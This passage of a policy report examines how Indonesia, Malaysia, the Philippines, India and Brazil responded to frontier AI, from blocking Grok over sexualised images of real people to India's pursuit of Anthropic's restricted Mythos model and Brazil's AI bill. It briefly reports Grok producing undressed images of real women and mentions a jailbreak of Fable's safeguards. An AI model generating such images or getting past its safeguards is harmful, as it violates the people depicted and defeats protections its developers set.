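The most specific public description of a fix came from Britain, where Ofcom (2026) recorded on 15 January that X said it had implemented measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images of others. This description covers only the Grok account on X, so it is unclear what the separate Grok app would still do.

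As of early December 2026, none of the three governments appears to have blocked Grok again. Neither X nor the Indonesian ministry appears to have published the written commitment or any results of the promised verification, so the public has little way to tell whether Grok has caused no new problems since February or the ministry has stopped looking closely.

### How much the blocks achieved

The blocks were weak protection for the people in the pictures. A Malaysian user could get around one with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Grok also answers inside X, where only X could reliably filter out its answers. An internet provider generally can't do so without blocking the rest of X, because the traffic is encrypted. Most importantly, an order to Malaysian internet providers doesn't stop someone in London or Texas from asking Grok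 to undress a woman in Kuala Lumpur, so she is safer only if xAI changes Grok itself.

The blocks therefore mattered mostly as pressure on xAI, and their effect is hard to separate from that of pressure from elsewhere. xAI restricted its image tools to subscribers two days before any country blocked Grok. By the time X announced the stronger measures, Indonesia and Malaysia had been blocking Grok for four or five days, but Ofcom had also opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make advertisers and payment providers withdraw from a platform. On the day the investigation opened, Kendall announced plans to make it a crime to supply tools for creating nude images without consent. Musk was clearly paying attention to the British government, which he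 had called "fascist" over the preceding weekend.

The Philippine block is very unlikely to have caused the stronger measures, because officials announced it on the same day that Ofcom recorded those measures. The EU's investigation, which began in late January, also came too late to have caused them, although European officials had been criticising Grok for weeks.

My best reading of these dates would give most of the credit to the combined pressure.

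Indonesia's experience with Reddit, an American discussion site, also suggests that a block alone may not be enough to make a company comply. The government blocked Reddit in 2015 over content that broke its censorship rules and restored access only on 3 July 2026, according to Antara News' *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance* (2026). By then Reddit had begun geoblocking for Indonesian users and had removed content the government considered illegal, mostly related to gambling and pornography. It still had to register as an operator. During the 11-year block, Indonesians generally reached the site through VPNs or alternative domain name services, and Reddit evidently could tolerate the situation.

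Indonesia's block on Grok lasted 22 days under much the same system. One likely reason the case differed from Reddit's is that Indonesia wanted Reddit to hide material that is legal in many of Reddit's other markets, which meant doing extra work for Indonesia alone. Indonesia wanted xAI to add safeguards close to those Britain was already demanding. Once xAI had built them for Britain, promising them to Indonesia as well took little effort.

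The blocks did win some concessions that British pressure would not have brought to Southeast Asia. Malaysia had received only perfunctory replies in early January, but ten days after the block X's representatives were discussing Malaysian law with ministry officials. Indonesia received a written commitment, and Philippine officials examined the safeguards. Washington's reaction may have made these concessions easier to win. Trajano observes that a row between the United States and Britain over Grok drew much of the attention, which perhaps left the three governments less exposed to American retaliation.

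### The same powers and lawful speech

Critics object that Indonesia's system gives officials the same power over political speech as over pornography. CIPS finds the definition of "negative content" too broad and notes that the rules lack clear guidance on grey areas such as political criticism and satire. Global Press Journal describes a case in which the ministry demanded that X take down a history outlet's post about the mass rapes of 1998.

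The ministry has tightened the system since Grok's return. In early March 2026, Meutya and other officials inspected Meta's Jakarta office to press the company to follow Indonesian law, according to Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026). On 13 March, a ministerial decree gave platforms four hours to respond to takedown orders, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported. The ministry denies that the deadline is meant to silence the public, according to Berlian's *Komdigi Tegaskan Aturan Takedown 4 Jam Bukan untuk Membungkam Masyarakat* (2026). But the deadline gives companies little time to check whether an order is lawful and a strong reason to comply first.

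On 12 November 2026 the digital rights group SAFEnet and the media monitor Remotivi published a count of restricted or removed social media posts. *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026) summarises their findings:

| | Release of 8 September | Release of 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| Posts restricted or removed | 73 | 127 |
| Attributed to ministry requests | 66 (about 90%) | 94 (74%) |
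| Attributed to platforms' own rules | 7 (9.6%) | 33 (26%) |

Of the 127 posts, 32 criticised the president and another 32 criticised officials or the government. Thirteen concerned forest and land fires. Two users who wrote on X that the president had been slow to put out the fires received notices citing a ministry request over allegedly unlawful content. So did someone who mourned the animals caught in a fire at Way Kambas. On Meta's Threads, restricted posts were usually hidden from Indonesian internet addresses but remained visible abroad.

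These figures are good evidence that takedown requests included political criticism, but they can't show how often. The groups depend on people filling in a complaint form. Some victims will be too afraid to do so, and people whose gambling advertisements were removed are unlikely to complain to a free-speech group. Antara News' *Indonesia removes 5.15M negative posts, including 4M gambling items* (2026) reports that the ministry took down 5.15 million items, about 4 million of them related to gambling. The 94 posts are a tiny fraction of that total, but nobody outside the ministry can check how many of the million or so items unrelated to gambling were political.

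The ministry's reply was partly conciliatory. On 13 November, Mediodecci Lustarini, a senior official, welcomed the monitoring as a form of public control and offered to open the ministry's records and match them against the complaints, according to *Ramai Pembatasan Konten Kritik, Komdigi Ajak SAFEnet dan Remotivi Cocokkan Data* (Alfianto, 2026). Mediodecci conceded that errors were possible, but said the ministry could not yet identify the 94 cases and that its own count might be higher or lower. Four days later, Meutya did not attend a public debate held by civil society groups. Another official, Fifi Aleyda Yahya, said the government's job was to listen to the public rather than debate with it, and asked critics to hand over their documents, according to *Komdigi Ungkap Alasan Meutya Hafid Tak Hadiri Tantangan Debat SAFEnet* (Prayoga, 2026). Some of those documents are notices that name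 the ministry, so the ministry should be able to trace at least those cases in its own files.

Indonesian courts may narrow these powers. In September 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government must give notice and reasons before it cuts off access to content (Wisesa 2026, *MK*). In mid-November the ministry was preparing a notice procedure but had not announced when it would start. A coalition that includes SAFEnet and Remotivi has also asked the Supreme Court to review the 2019 regulation on electronic systems, which the coalition sees as the basis for the takedowns (EU SEE, *CSO coalition challenges content takedowns under Prabowo*).

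A notice rule would not have done much to protect Grok. Malaysia sent two notices, read two replies and still blocked the service eight days after the first notice. The rule would matter far more to someone criticising the president, because the delay would give them time to contest the order before the post disappeared.

### Why images were easier to act on than capabilities

These governments were unusually well equipped to act against sexual images of real people. Anyone could see the problem, and victims could come forward. Existing statutes already banned such images, so officials could check a picture against the law. They could also test the developer's fix in an afternoon by entering similar prompts again, without access to the model's internals. A filter for such images costs a developer little, and few politicians anywhere would defend the right to make them.

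Suppose instead that a new model can find and exploit flaws in a power company's software. The public may never see anything the model produces. To establish the danger, a regulator needs specialists, a safe copy of the software to attack and preferably a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The capability alone breaks no obscenity or cybercrime law, so the regulator would have to rely on a legal duty covering the model itself, which most countries have not enacted.

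An access block is also a poor remedy for this kind of danger. If Indonesia blocked the model, an attacker in another country could still use it against an Indonesian power company, while the company's own security staff would lose a tool for finding the flaws first.

The MCMC tried to address the model itself when it rejected X's replies for ignoring risks in Grok's design. It could support that complaint because the images were already circulating. Trajano recommends that Southeast Asian governments go further and require developers to assess risks, build safety into image tools and talk with regulators before releasing a product. Indonesia could write such duties into its draft AI regulations, but its officials would then have to judge a developer's account of harms that have not happened yet.

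## India regulates lightly and seeks access to restricted models

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked a chatbot that their citizens could easily replace, but in 2026 India wanted access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic keeps from the general public because it is so good at finding flaws in software. India had a very large market and few binding rules for AI developers, so its experience is a fair test of whether market size and light regulation get a country better access.

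### The permission rule of March 2024

In April 2023 the Indian government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. But on 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) surprised the industry by issuing an advisory telling companies to get the government's permission before releasing untested models in India. MeitY demanded immediate compliance, according to Carnegie India (2024), and also told companies to act against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes.

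The requirement to get permission before release, which is about as strict as a model-level duty gets, lasted two weeks. After sharp criticism, MeitY issued a revised advisory on 15 March that dropped it. In the revised text, MeitY tells companies to follow existing internet law, avoid bias, warn users that a model's answers may be wrong, and mark possible deepfakes so that others can identify them. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's guide, still listed this text in July 2026.

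Neither version was binding law, but MeitY has since proposed giving its advisories more force. Under draft rules first published on 30 March 2026, online services would have to follow MeitY's written advisories or risk losing "safe harbour", their legal protection from liability for what users post. Each advisory would have to state its legal basis. Consultation closed on 7 May, and the rules were still a draft on 1 July.

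If MeitY adopts them, a future ministry could revive something like the 2024 permission rule without going to Parliament. Some observers think safe harbour already works a little like this. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) describes MeitY's notices to WhatsApp about a username feature, which led people to ask whether the ministry was using safe harbour to approve products before launch.

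### Voluntary guidelines and a delayed law

On 5 November 2025, MeitY published the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas. They rely on voluntary measures, new institutions and technical tools. The foreword criticises the concentration of computing power, data and models among "a few global players", but the guidelines put no enforceable duty on those companies. On 19 December, the government told the upper house of Parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could handle most risks, and that it did not need one overarching AI law at that stage.

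The government kept to that position for less than seven months. On 9 July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said the ministry would start drafting AI regulation. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month and called for a "techno-legal solution" in which industry would take primary responsibility for the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not explain the change.

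Mythos was probably part of the reason. *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026) cites officials who said the government was likely to set up a command centre for cyber threats from advanced models, and that the new law would give it legal authority. The centre would probably include representatives of frontier developers, so these companies could be advising it on the risks of their own products.

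The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments. India has no general AI law and, without the paper, no public outline of one.

Some sectors have tighter rules. Since February 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, has held the firms it supervises responsible for the consequences of any AI output they rely on, whether they built the tool or bought it. This binding duty applies to firms' use of AI, even when the model was developed abroad. The telecoms regulator proposed similar duties in late October 2026, including board-approved AI policies and reports of serious incidents. MeitY sources told the news agency PTI that they supported such sector rules because "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone".

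### Binding rules for synthetic content

India's main binding rules on generative AI took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after MeitY published the final version. They cover artificial or altered audio and images that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. They do not cover text, which is most of what chatbots produce.

Services that let people make or share such material must use reasonable technical measures to stop unlawful uses and prominently label the lawful material. Large social media companies must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. Once a court or the government orders a company to remove unlawful content, the company has three hours to comply. For certain sensitive material, including deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent, the limit is two hours. Both limits are shorter than the four hours Indonesia introduced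 the following month, and they raise the same worry about hasty removals.

These rules would have fitted the Grok scandal well, because they apply to both the tool that makes an image and the platform that carries it. The penalty is less suited to AI developers. A company that breaks the rules may lose its safe harbour, which protects a service from liability for other people's content. That is a serious threat to X or Meta, which carry posts by millions of users, but a chatbot writes its own answers. Nadkarni reports that when a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots qualify for safe harbour, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service and what the AI system does. If a chatbot never had safe harbour, its developer can't lose it, though courts could then hold the developer directly liable for unlawful output.

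### A compulsory licence for training data

In December 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which is responsible for copyright, published a working paper on how AI developers should pay for the works they train on. It proposes what Mondaq calls a hybrid licensing system, in which the law would let developers train on copyrighted work without publishers' permission but require them to pay royalties. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and courts could review them, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026).

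Under a compulsory licence, rights holders give up the threat to withhold Indian books, news and music in exchange for payment. That is a reasonable trade for small publishers, since few could negotiate with OpenAI on their own or find out whether it had used their work. A newspaper group or film studio with a valuable archive might have got more by bargaining alone.

The proposal has since stalled. The committee behind it promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 24 July, the Delhi High Court weakened the case for payment when it refused interim relief to the news agency ANI, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The court found at this preliminary stage that India's fair-dealing exception covers storing ANI's literary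 works to train a language model, and that ANI had not shown that ChatGPT's answers substantially reproduced its reports.

If that view survives, a developer can train on such works for free unless Parliament changes the law, so it has little reason to accept a licence voluntarily. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports two of the court's practical concerns, that an injunction would hurt millions of ChatGPT users and the development of language models in India, and that training would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources. The second concern is a stronger objection to private deals with every publisher than to the department's proposal, because one statutory licence would avoid most of that cost.

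### How Mythos reached a few Indian organisations

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release that gave about 50 organisations a preview version of Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Business Today (2026) describes the early partners as technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies in the United States.

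Indians who use Apple or Microsoft products would benefit from the resulting patches. But nobody in the programme had an obvious reason to examine software written for an Indian bank or ministry, though an attacker with a similar model might have one. On 5 May SEBI, India's securities regulator, issued an advisory on AI tools "such as 'Mythos'" and set up a task force. On 25 May CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to patch critical flaws within hours.

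MeitY and Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, held meetings to seek access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 2 June, Anthropic expanded its programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. The expansion followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, the US government and others, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Fewer than ten Indian organisations, some public and some private, were given access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants.

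The expansion reached at least 15 countries, and press reports named 14 of them: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. TechCrunch called them "countries friendly to the U.S." in a passage quoted by Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. India is the only developing country among the 14 named.

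### The American order of 12 June

India's new access looked much less secure ten days later, when the US export-control directive of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was on general sale, for everyone. The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic set out its objections in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It complied with the directive, but argued that recalling models for such narrow weaknesses across the industry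 would essentially stop all new releases.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider how they would check the nationality of their AI users. The focus on nationality was the worst feature of the order for India. Anthropic now serves Indian customers from Amazon data centres in India, which helps with rules on where data must stay, but an order that bars Indian citizens would make the model unusable there too.

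On 26 June Washington let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

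Only Fable came back to the Indian public on 1 July. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reports that Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations. Indian users' access to the three models changed as follows:

| 2026 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 12 June | A few Indian organisations | Possibly some Indian agencies | General public |
| 12–30 June | Not named in the directive | None | None |
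| Mid-August | A few Indian organisations | None reported | General public |

The entry for Indian agencies is based on Aryan, who reports that they briefly used Anthropic's "latest" models before the cutoff but doesn't say which ones. Switching to another American developer might not have helped India much. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

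### Talks with Washington and the company

Krishnan was in Washington before the controls ended, for a summit on AI supply chains. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said on 25 June, adding that India could not build a foreign model into public services if it might lose access. American officials explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI.

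This assurance was useful but weak. The report mentions no written text, no definition of a trusted partner and no notice period before a future cutoff. India had been on the friendly list on 2 June, but the directive still treated Indians like all other foreigners.

By 3 July India was asking the US government to let it into Project Glasswing, although a few Indian organisations were already in it. Perhaps CERT-In was not among them, or India wanted wider access than Anthropic had granted. Krishnan said on 13 July that the government had raised the matter with both Washington and the developers, and described "a formal process" still under negotiation. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, adds that Krishnan acknowledged that American export restrictions were a hurdle.

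MeitY sources said on 3 November that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos, about seven months after the first release and five months after the first Indian organisations did. According to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), the agency is testing the model on limited data in an isolated environment. The sources said the agency would go slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem".

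That caution makes sense because CERT-In has to give Mythos the code behind a tax system to have it checked, and the findings amount to a list of ways to break in. If Anthropic runs the model on its own servers, as it does for ordinary customers, a foreign company could hold both the code and the findings. Anthropic has not published the terms, so it is unclear where the model runs, which version CERT-In has, whether the US government approved the arrangement and whether India gave anything in return.

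### What India used in the meantime

During the talks, CERT-In set up a "war room" where staff used other AI models to look for and fix software flaws. Krishnan called it a dry run for Mythos. News reports did not name the models used.

Two reports give different versions of Krishnan's estimate of how well these substitutes worked. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Krishnan said on 3 July that existing models could carry out 60 to 70 percent of the testing exercise. Ten days later, IANS reported that the substitutes had 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capabilities. A model could do two-thirds of the tests, such as routine scans for known kinds of error, and be useless for the rest. Neither report explains where the number came from.

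The second version could set the substitute's share too high for the hardest work. In the July test that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the open-weight model Kimi K3 never took full control of the target software, so the substitute's share would be zero on that measure. But CERT-In's war room may not have used Kimi K3, and most of a defender's work is easier than taking full control of a system.

Even if the 65 percent figure were accurate, defenders could still be exposed to attackers with better models. Suppose a payment system has 20 serious flaws and the substitutes find 13. Fixing those 13 is well worth doing because it stops every attacker who has only the same tools, but an attacker with a model as good as Mythos could still find the other seven and may need only one. The substitutes probably gave India good protection against ordinary criminals and much less against a state with a frontier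 model.

### Fund Indian models or rely on open-weight ones

The June shutdown immediately revived an argument about whether India should build its own frontier models. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, and calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models instead. The government asked its think tank, Niti Aayog, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, according to *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar, 2026).

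The proposed fund would spend nearly five times as much each year as the government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has been allocated in total (about ₹104 billion). The Mission had brought in more than 38,000 graphics processors by June. By late July the government had approved 9.3 million processor-hours for 237 projects, equivalent to running all 38,000 processors for about ten days.

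This computing time is also far too little to train a frontier model. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. Even if the government cancelled every other project and used all 9.3 million hours to train one model, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 13 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. The government has instead chosen 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones.

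Spreading the money this way fits the official view before the shutdown. The Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its annual economic survey, argued that pursuing scale for its own sake was "neither efficient nor necessary" given the country's limited capital, computing power and energy. It recommended building AI for particular sectors from the bottom up. Rising costs strengthen that case. If the price of a leading model doubles each year, the slowest growth Woodward and Rogoyski give, a fund that could pay for a whole model today could pay for only a quarter of one two years from now.

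The case for spending more is that small models can't replace Mythos and that, as the shutdown showed, access to a foreign model can end overnight. An American order couldn't cut off access to an Indian model, although the Nvidia chips used to train it are also subject to US export controls.

Open-weight models offer a cheaper kind of independence, because nobody can switch off a copy that an Indian agency has downloaded. Businesses elsewhere turned to them quickly during the shutdown. Aishwarya Lakshmi T recounts that the startup Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models. India's outside option for customer service or translation is therefore good and improving.

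Open-weight models are considerably worse than restricted models at finding flaws in critical software and may miss the flaws that matter most. A domestic frontier model would take years to build, so neither option fully solves India's problem with Mythos. On present evidence, the sensible course for India is to use open-weight models for most public services and keep negotiating for the few restricted models whose advantage is large.

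### What India's size bought

Stan calls India Anthropic's second-largest market, while Aishwarya Lakshmi T puts it at 5.8 percent of the company's customer base in 2025. Both can be true if Americans make up a very large share of customers and every other country has a small share. India has about 18 percent of the world's people, roughly three times its share of Anthropic's customers.

India's share of revenue is probably lower still, because Indian customers are likely to spend less on average, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a figure. Even if Indian customers spent as much as others, losing India would cost Anthropic about one-seventeenth of its sales. The US government cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's best public model in an afternoon, so when the two governments want different things, Anthropic will almost certainly obey the US.

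India's size has brought some benefits. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru, its second in Asia after Tokyo, and hired senior business and policy staff in India. It also agreed to supply Claude to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company that builds software for banks and governments worldwide. Anthropic wanted all of this for commercial reasons, so India did not need to bargain hard.

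India's size may have helped it with Mythos in another way. Project Glasswing is meant for organisations where a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. India has several systems of that scale, including its digital identity and payment networks, whereas a country the size of Rwanda has none. Scale could therefore help a large poor country even if it brings Anthropic little revenue. But it can't be enough on its own, because Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil each have more than 200 million people and none was among the 14 countries named in June.

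### Whether light regulation helped

The list of countries in the June expansion is also the best available test of whether India's light regulation helped. Strict rules evidently did not keep countries out. Seven of the 14 are members of the European Union, which has the most demanding AI law of any large market, and the list also includes South Korea, whose AI law took effect in January 2026. Light regulation was not enough to get a country in, because the named countries include none from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, where few governments had a binding AI law.

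The timing of India's own policy suggests much the same. Vaishnaw said on 23 October that AI needed a law, and 11 days later MeitY sources said that CERT-In had Mythos. The talks had presumably begun well before the speech, and a promise to consult does not yet burden anyone. Still, India's access widened while its stated position was hardening, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that access was a reward for regulating lightly.

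American decisions explain more of what happened. Anthropic worked with the US government before choosing the new partners in June. The shutdown affected strictly and lightly regulated countries alike, and it ended because Anthropic satisfied the US government. American officials also gave the assurance about future access. American decisions probably did not determine everything, since Anthropic seems to have had some choice over which organisations to admit, and nobody has said publicly who made the final decision on CERT-In.

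Light regulation could have indirectly helped India seek access to restricted models by making it look like a friendlier partner. Earlier in 2026, India and the United States reached a trade deal that cut the American tariff on Indian goods from 25 to 18 percent and eased India's access to advanced chips. No public evidence connects India's AI rules to that deal or to Mythos, and MeitY said it avoided tight general rules because of their effect on Indian industry. A consultation paper proposing testing requirements for foreign models would make it clearer whether India's rules affect its access, since Anthropic and Washington would then have a specific rule to object to.

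## Brazil writes an AI law under US trade pressure

Brazil, unlike India, has been trying since 2023 to pass a general AI law with fines, duties on developers and payments to authors. Its Senate approved the bill in December 2024, but two years later the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had apparently still not voted on it. Meanwhile, the United States put tariffs on Brazilian goods, partly because of how Brazil's courts treat American social media companies. The tariffs may not explain the AI bill's delay, since on 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a different bill, on competition in digital markets, that members of the US Congress had asked Washington to oppose.

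### The order that stopped Meta's AI training

Brazil handled its first serious dispute over generative AI under its 2018 data protection law, without needing an AI law. On 26 June 2024, a new Meta privacy policy took effect that let the company train its models on Brazilians' public posts and photos. On 2 July, the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) ordered Meta to stop.

The ANPD's main legal objection was to Meta's reliance on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without consent. It also found that Meta had explained the change poorly, made it too hard for people to object, and used children's and teenagers' data without proper safeguards. These findings were preliminary but sufficient for an urgent order.

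The penalty for disobeying the order was R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day, so ignoring it for all 59 days would have cost Meta less than R$3 million. Meta complied, and on 17 July it also suspended the generative AI tools it already offered in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August after approving a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, to wait 30 days after notifying them before using their data, and to provide a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use. It also agreed to exclude data from under-18s' accounts until the ANPD had decided the case.

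The fine probably had little to do with this outcome. Meta wanted to launch its AI assistant in Brazil, one of its largest markets, and could hardly do so while fighting the regulator over the data used to train it. The assistant launched there that October. The plan also took little extra work. Less than three weeks before the Brazilian order, Meta had put off similar training in the European Union at the Irish regulator's request, so it already had reason to build better notices and forms.

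Meta could still train on adults' posts unless they objected, which was what it most wanted. Most people don't read emails about privacy policies, so most Brazilian adults' public posts presumably became available for training. Meta also had the posts on its own servers and had not finished using them. The same approach would be harder to use against a developer that had collected Brazilian web pages years earlier, because a regulator can't easily remove data from a trained model.

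### What the AI bill would require

A commission of jurists drafted the original AI bill, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023. The version the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does.

The bill bans systems of "excessive risk", such as those that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways or let public authorities score citizens on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a university place, but whoever builds or uses them must assess their effects on people's rights, test them and provide human oversight. People affected by a high-risk system's decision can contest the decision and ask for an explanation and a human review.

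These duties apply largely to applications of AI, but the bill also has a section on general-purpose and generative models. Developers must assess the risks of these models before releasing them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also document its tests and any risks it could not reduce, use only lawfully collected data, and publish a summary of the training data. The bill defines systemic risk by a model's potential to seriously harm fundamental rights. Unlike California's law, the bill sets no computing threshold, so which models qualified would depend largely on how the regulator applied the definition.

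These duties are milder than India's short-lived rule of March 2024 because developers would not need permission to release a model. They would still be binding model-level duties on foreign companies, which few developing countries have enacted.

The ANPD would coordinate the system, while existing regulators would keep overseeing their own sectors, such as banking and health. Fines could reach 2 percent of a corporate group's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation. The cap applies to groups earning more than R$2.5 billion a year in Brazil, so the largest companies would pay a smaller share of their revenue than mid-sized ones. X paid R$28.6 million in 2024 to settle a single dispute, so the maximum fine would not deter a frontier developer. The regulator could also suspend a system, which would threaten a company with many Brazilian customers much more.

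The bill's copyright rules are tougher than its fines. Developers would have to disclose the protected works they used in training. Authors, musicians and publishers could refuse to let commercial developers use their works, and developers would have to pay those who agreed. Research institutions, libraries and schools would get an exemption for non-commercial work. India's proposed compulsory licence, by contrast, would not let rights holders there refuse.

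### What the Senate removed

The Senate's most important retreat was on social media. An earlier draft classed the algorithms that choose and recommend posts on large platforms as high-risk AI. Opposition senators objected that this would open the way to censorship. Shortly before the vote, the algorithms were taken off the list by Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, who was responsible for writing the text put to the vote. Large platforms had an interest in the change, but the opposition senators also had their own reasons, since many of their supporters thought the courts were already silencing them.

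Gomes also weakened a duty that would have affected many more companies. Earlier versions required a preliminary risk assessment for every AI system, but the approved text requires it only for general-purpose and generative models and treats it as good practice for the rest. The change addressed Brazilian industry's complaints about paperwork and saved local businesses money, while keeping the duty for developers of large models, most of which are foreign.

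The copyright chapter survived the Senate, where well-known musicians and artists had campaigned for it. On 5 November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still listed payment to rights holders among the bill's requirements.

### From platform liability to chatbots

On 26 June 2025, six months after the Senate dropped recommendation algorithms from the AI bill, the Supreme Court itself imposed new duties on the platforms. The ruling is the clearest institutional link between Brazil's disputes with social media companies and its rules for AI.

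The case concerned Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, under which a platform was liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove the post. By eight votes to three, the court held that this did not protect people's rights enough. A platform can now be liable for most kinds of unlawful content if it ignores a notice from the person affected, though liability for defamation and insult still requires a court order. It must act against some very serious content, such as child sexual abuse material or incitement to terrorism, without waiting for a notice, and is liable if it systematically fails to do so.

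The ruling presumed platforms liable for unlawful content in paid advertisements and in "artificial distribution networks", which the court described as chatbots or robots. The latter term was aimed at automated accounts that spread posts, and the court did not decide who is responsible for what a chatbot like ChatGPT writes in a private conversation. Article 19's protection, like safe harbour in India, may never have covered a chatbot's own answers.

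The ruling, which came less than a year after X withdrew its representative, also requires "internet application providers" active in Brazil to maintain an office and a representative there, with full powers to answer to the authorities, carry out court orders and pay fines. The 2014 law defines an internet application as a set of functions accessible through an internet-connected device, a definition that easily covers a chatbot. Brazil may therefore already have a local-representative rule for foreign AI developers, even though the ruling was about social media and the country's AI law is unfinished. It would take a case against a developer to confirm this.

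### The American tariff case

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. USTR itself decides whether a practice meets that standard. If it does, USTR can retaliate, usually with tariffs, without first winning a case at the World Trade Organization.

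USTR opened its Section 301 investigation of Brazil on 15 July 2025 at President Trump's direction. It covered digital trade and electronic payments, tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. Trump had already announced a separate 50 percent tariff to protest the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president and a Trump ally. The US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for that tariff in February 2026 (Price, 2026, *US imposing a 25% tariff on some Brazilian imports starting July 22*), but the ruling did not affect Section 301.

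On 1 June 2026 USTR (2026) found against Brazil in all six areas. Its digital findings concerned secret court orders to take down political posts and suspend US residents' profiles, sometimes worldwide. They also covered the fines, frozen accounts and site block (presumably of X in 2024) imposed on companies that disobeyed. USTR also objected to Pix, the free instant-payment system run by Brazil's central bank, as unfair to American payment companies.

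Brazil's reply, the Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), points out what USTR left out. According to the reply, USTR "expressly declined" to make findings about the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2025 or about limits on sending personal data abroad. Neither the AI bill nor the competition bill appears among the findings that USTR announced:

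| Brazilian measure | American position in 2026 |
|---|---|
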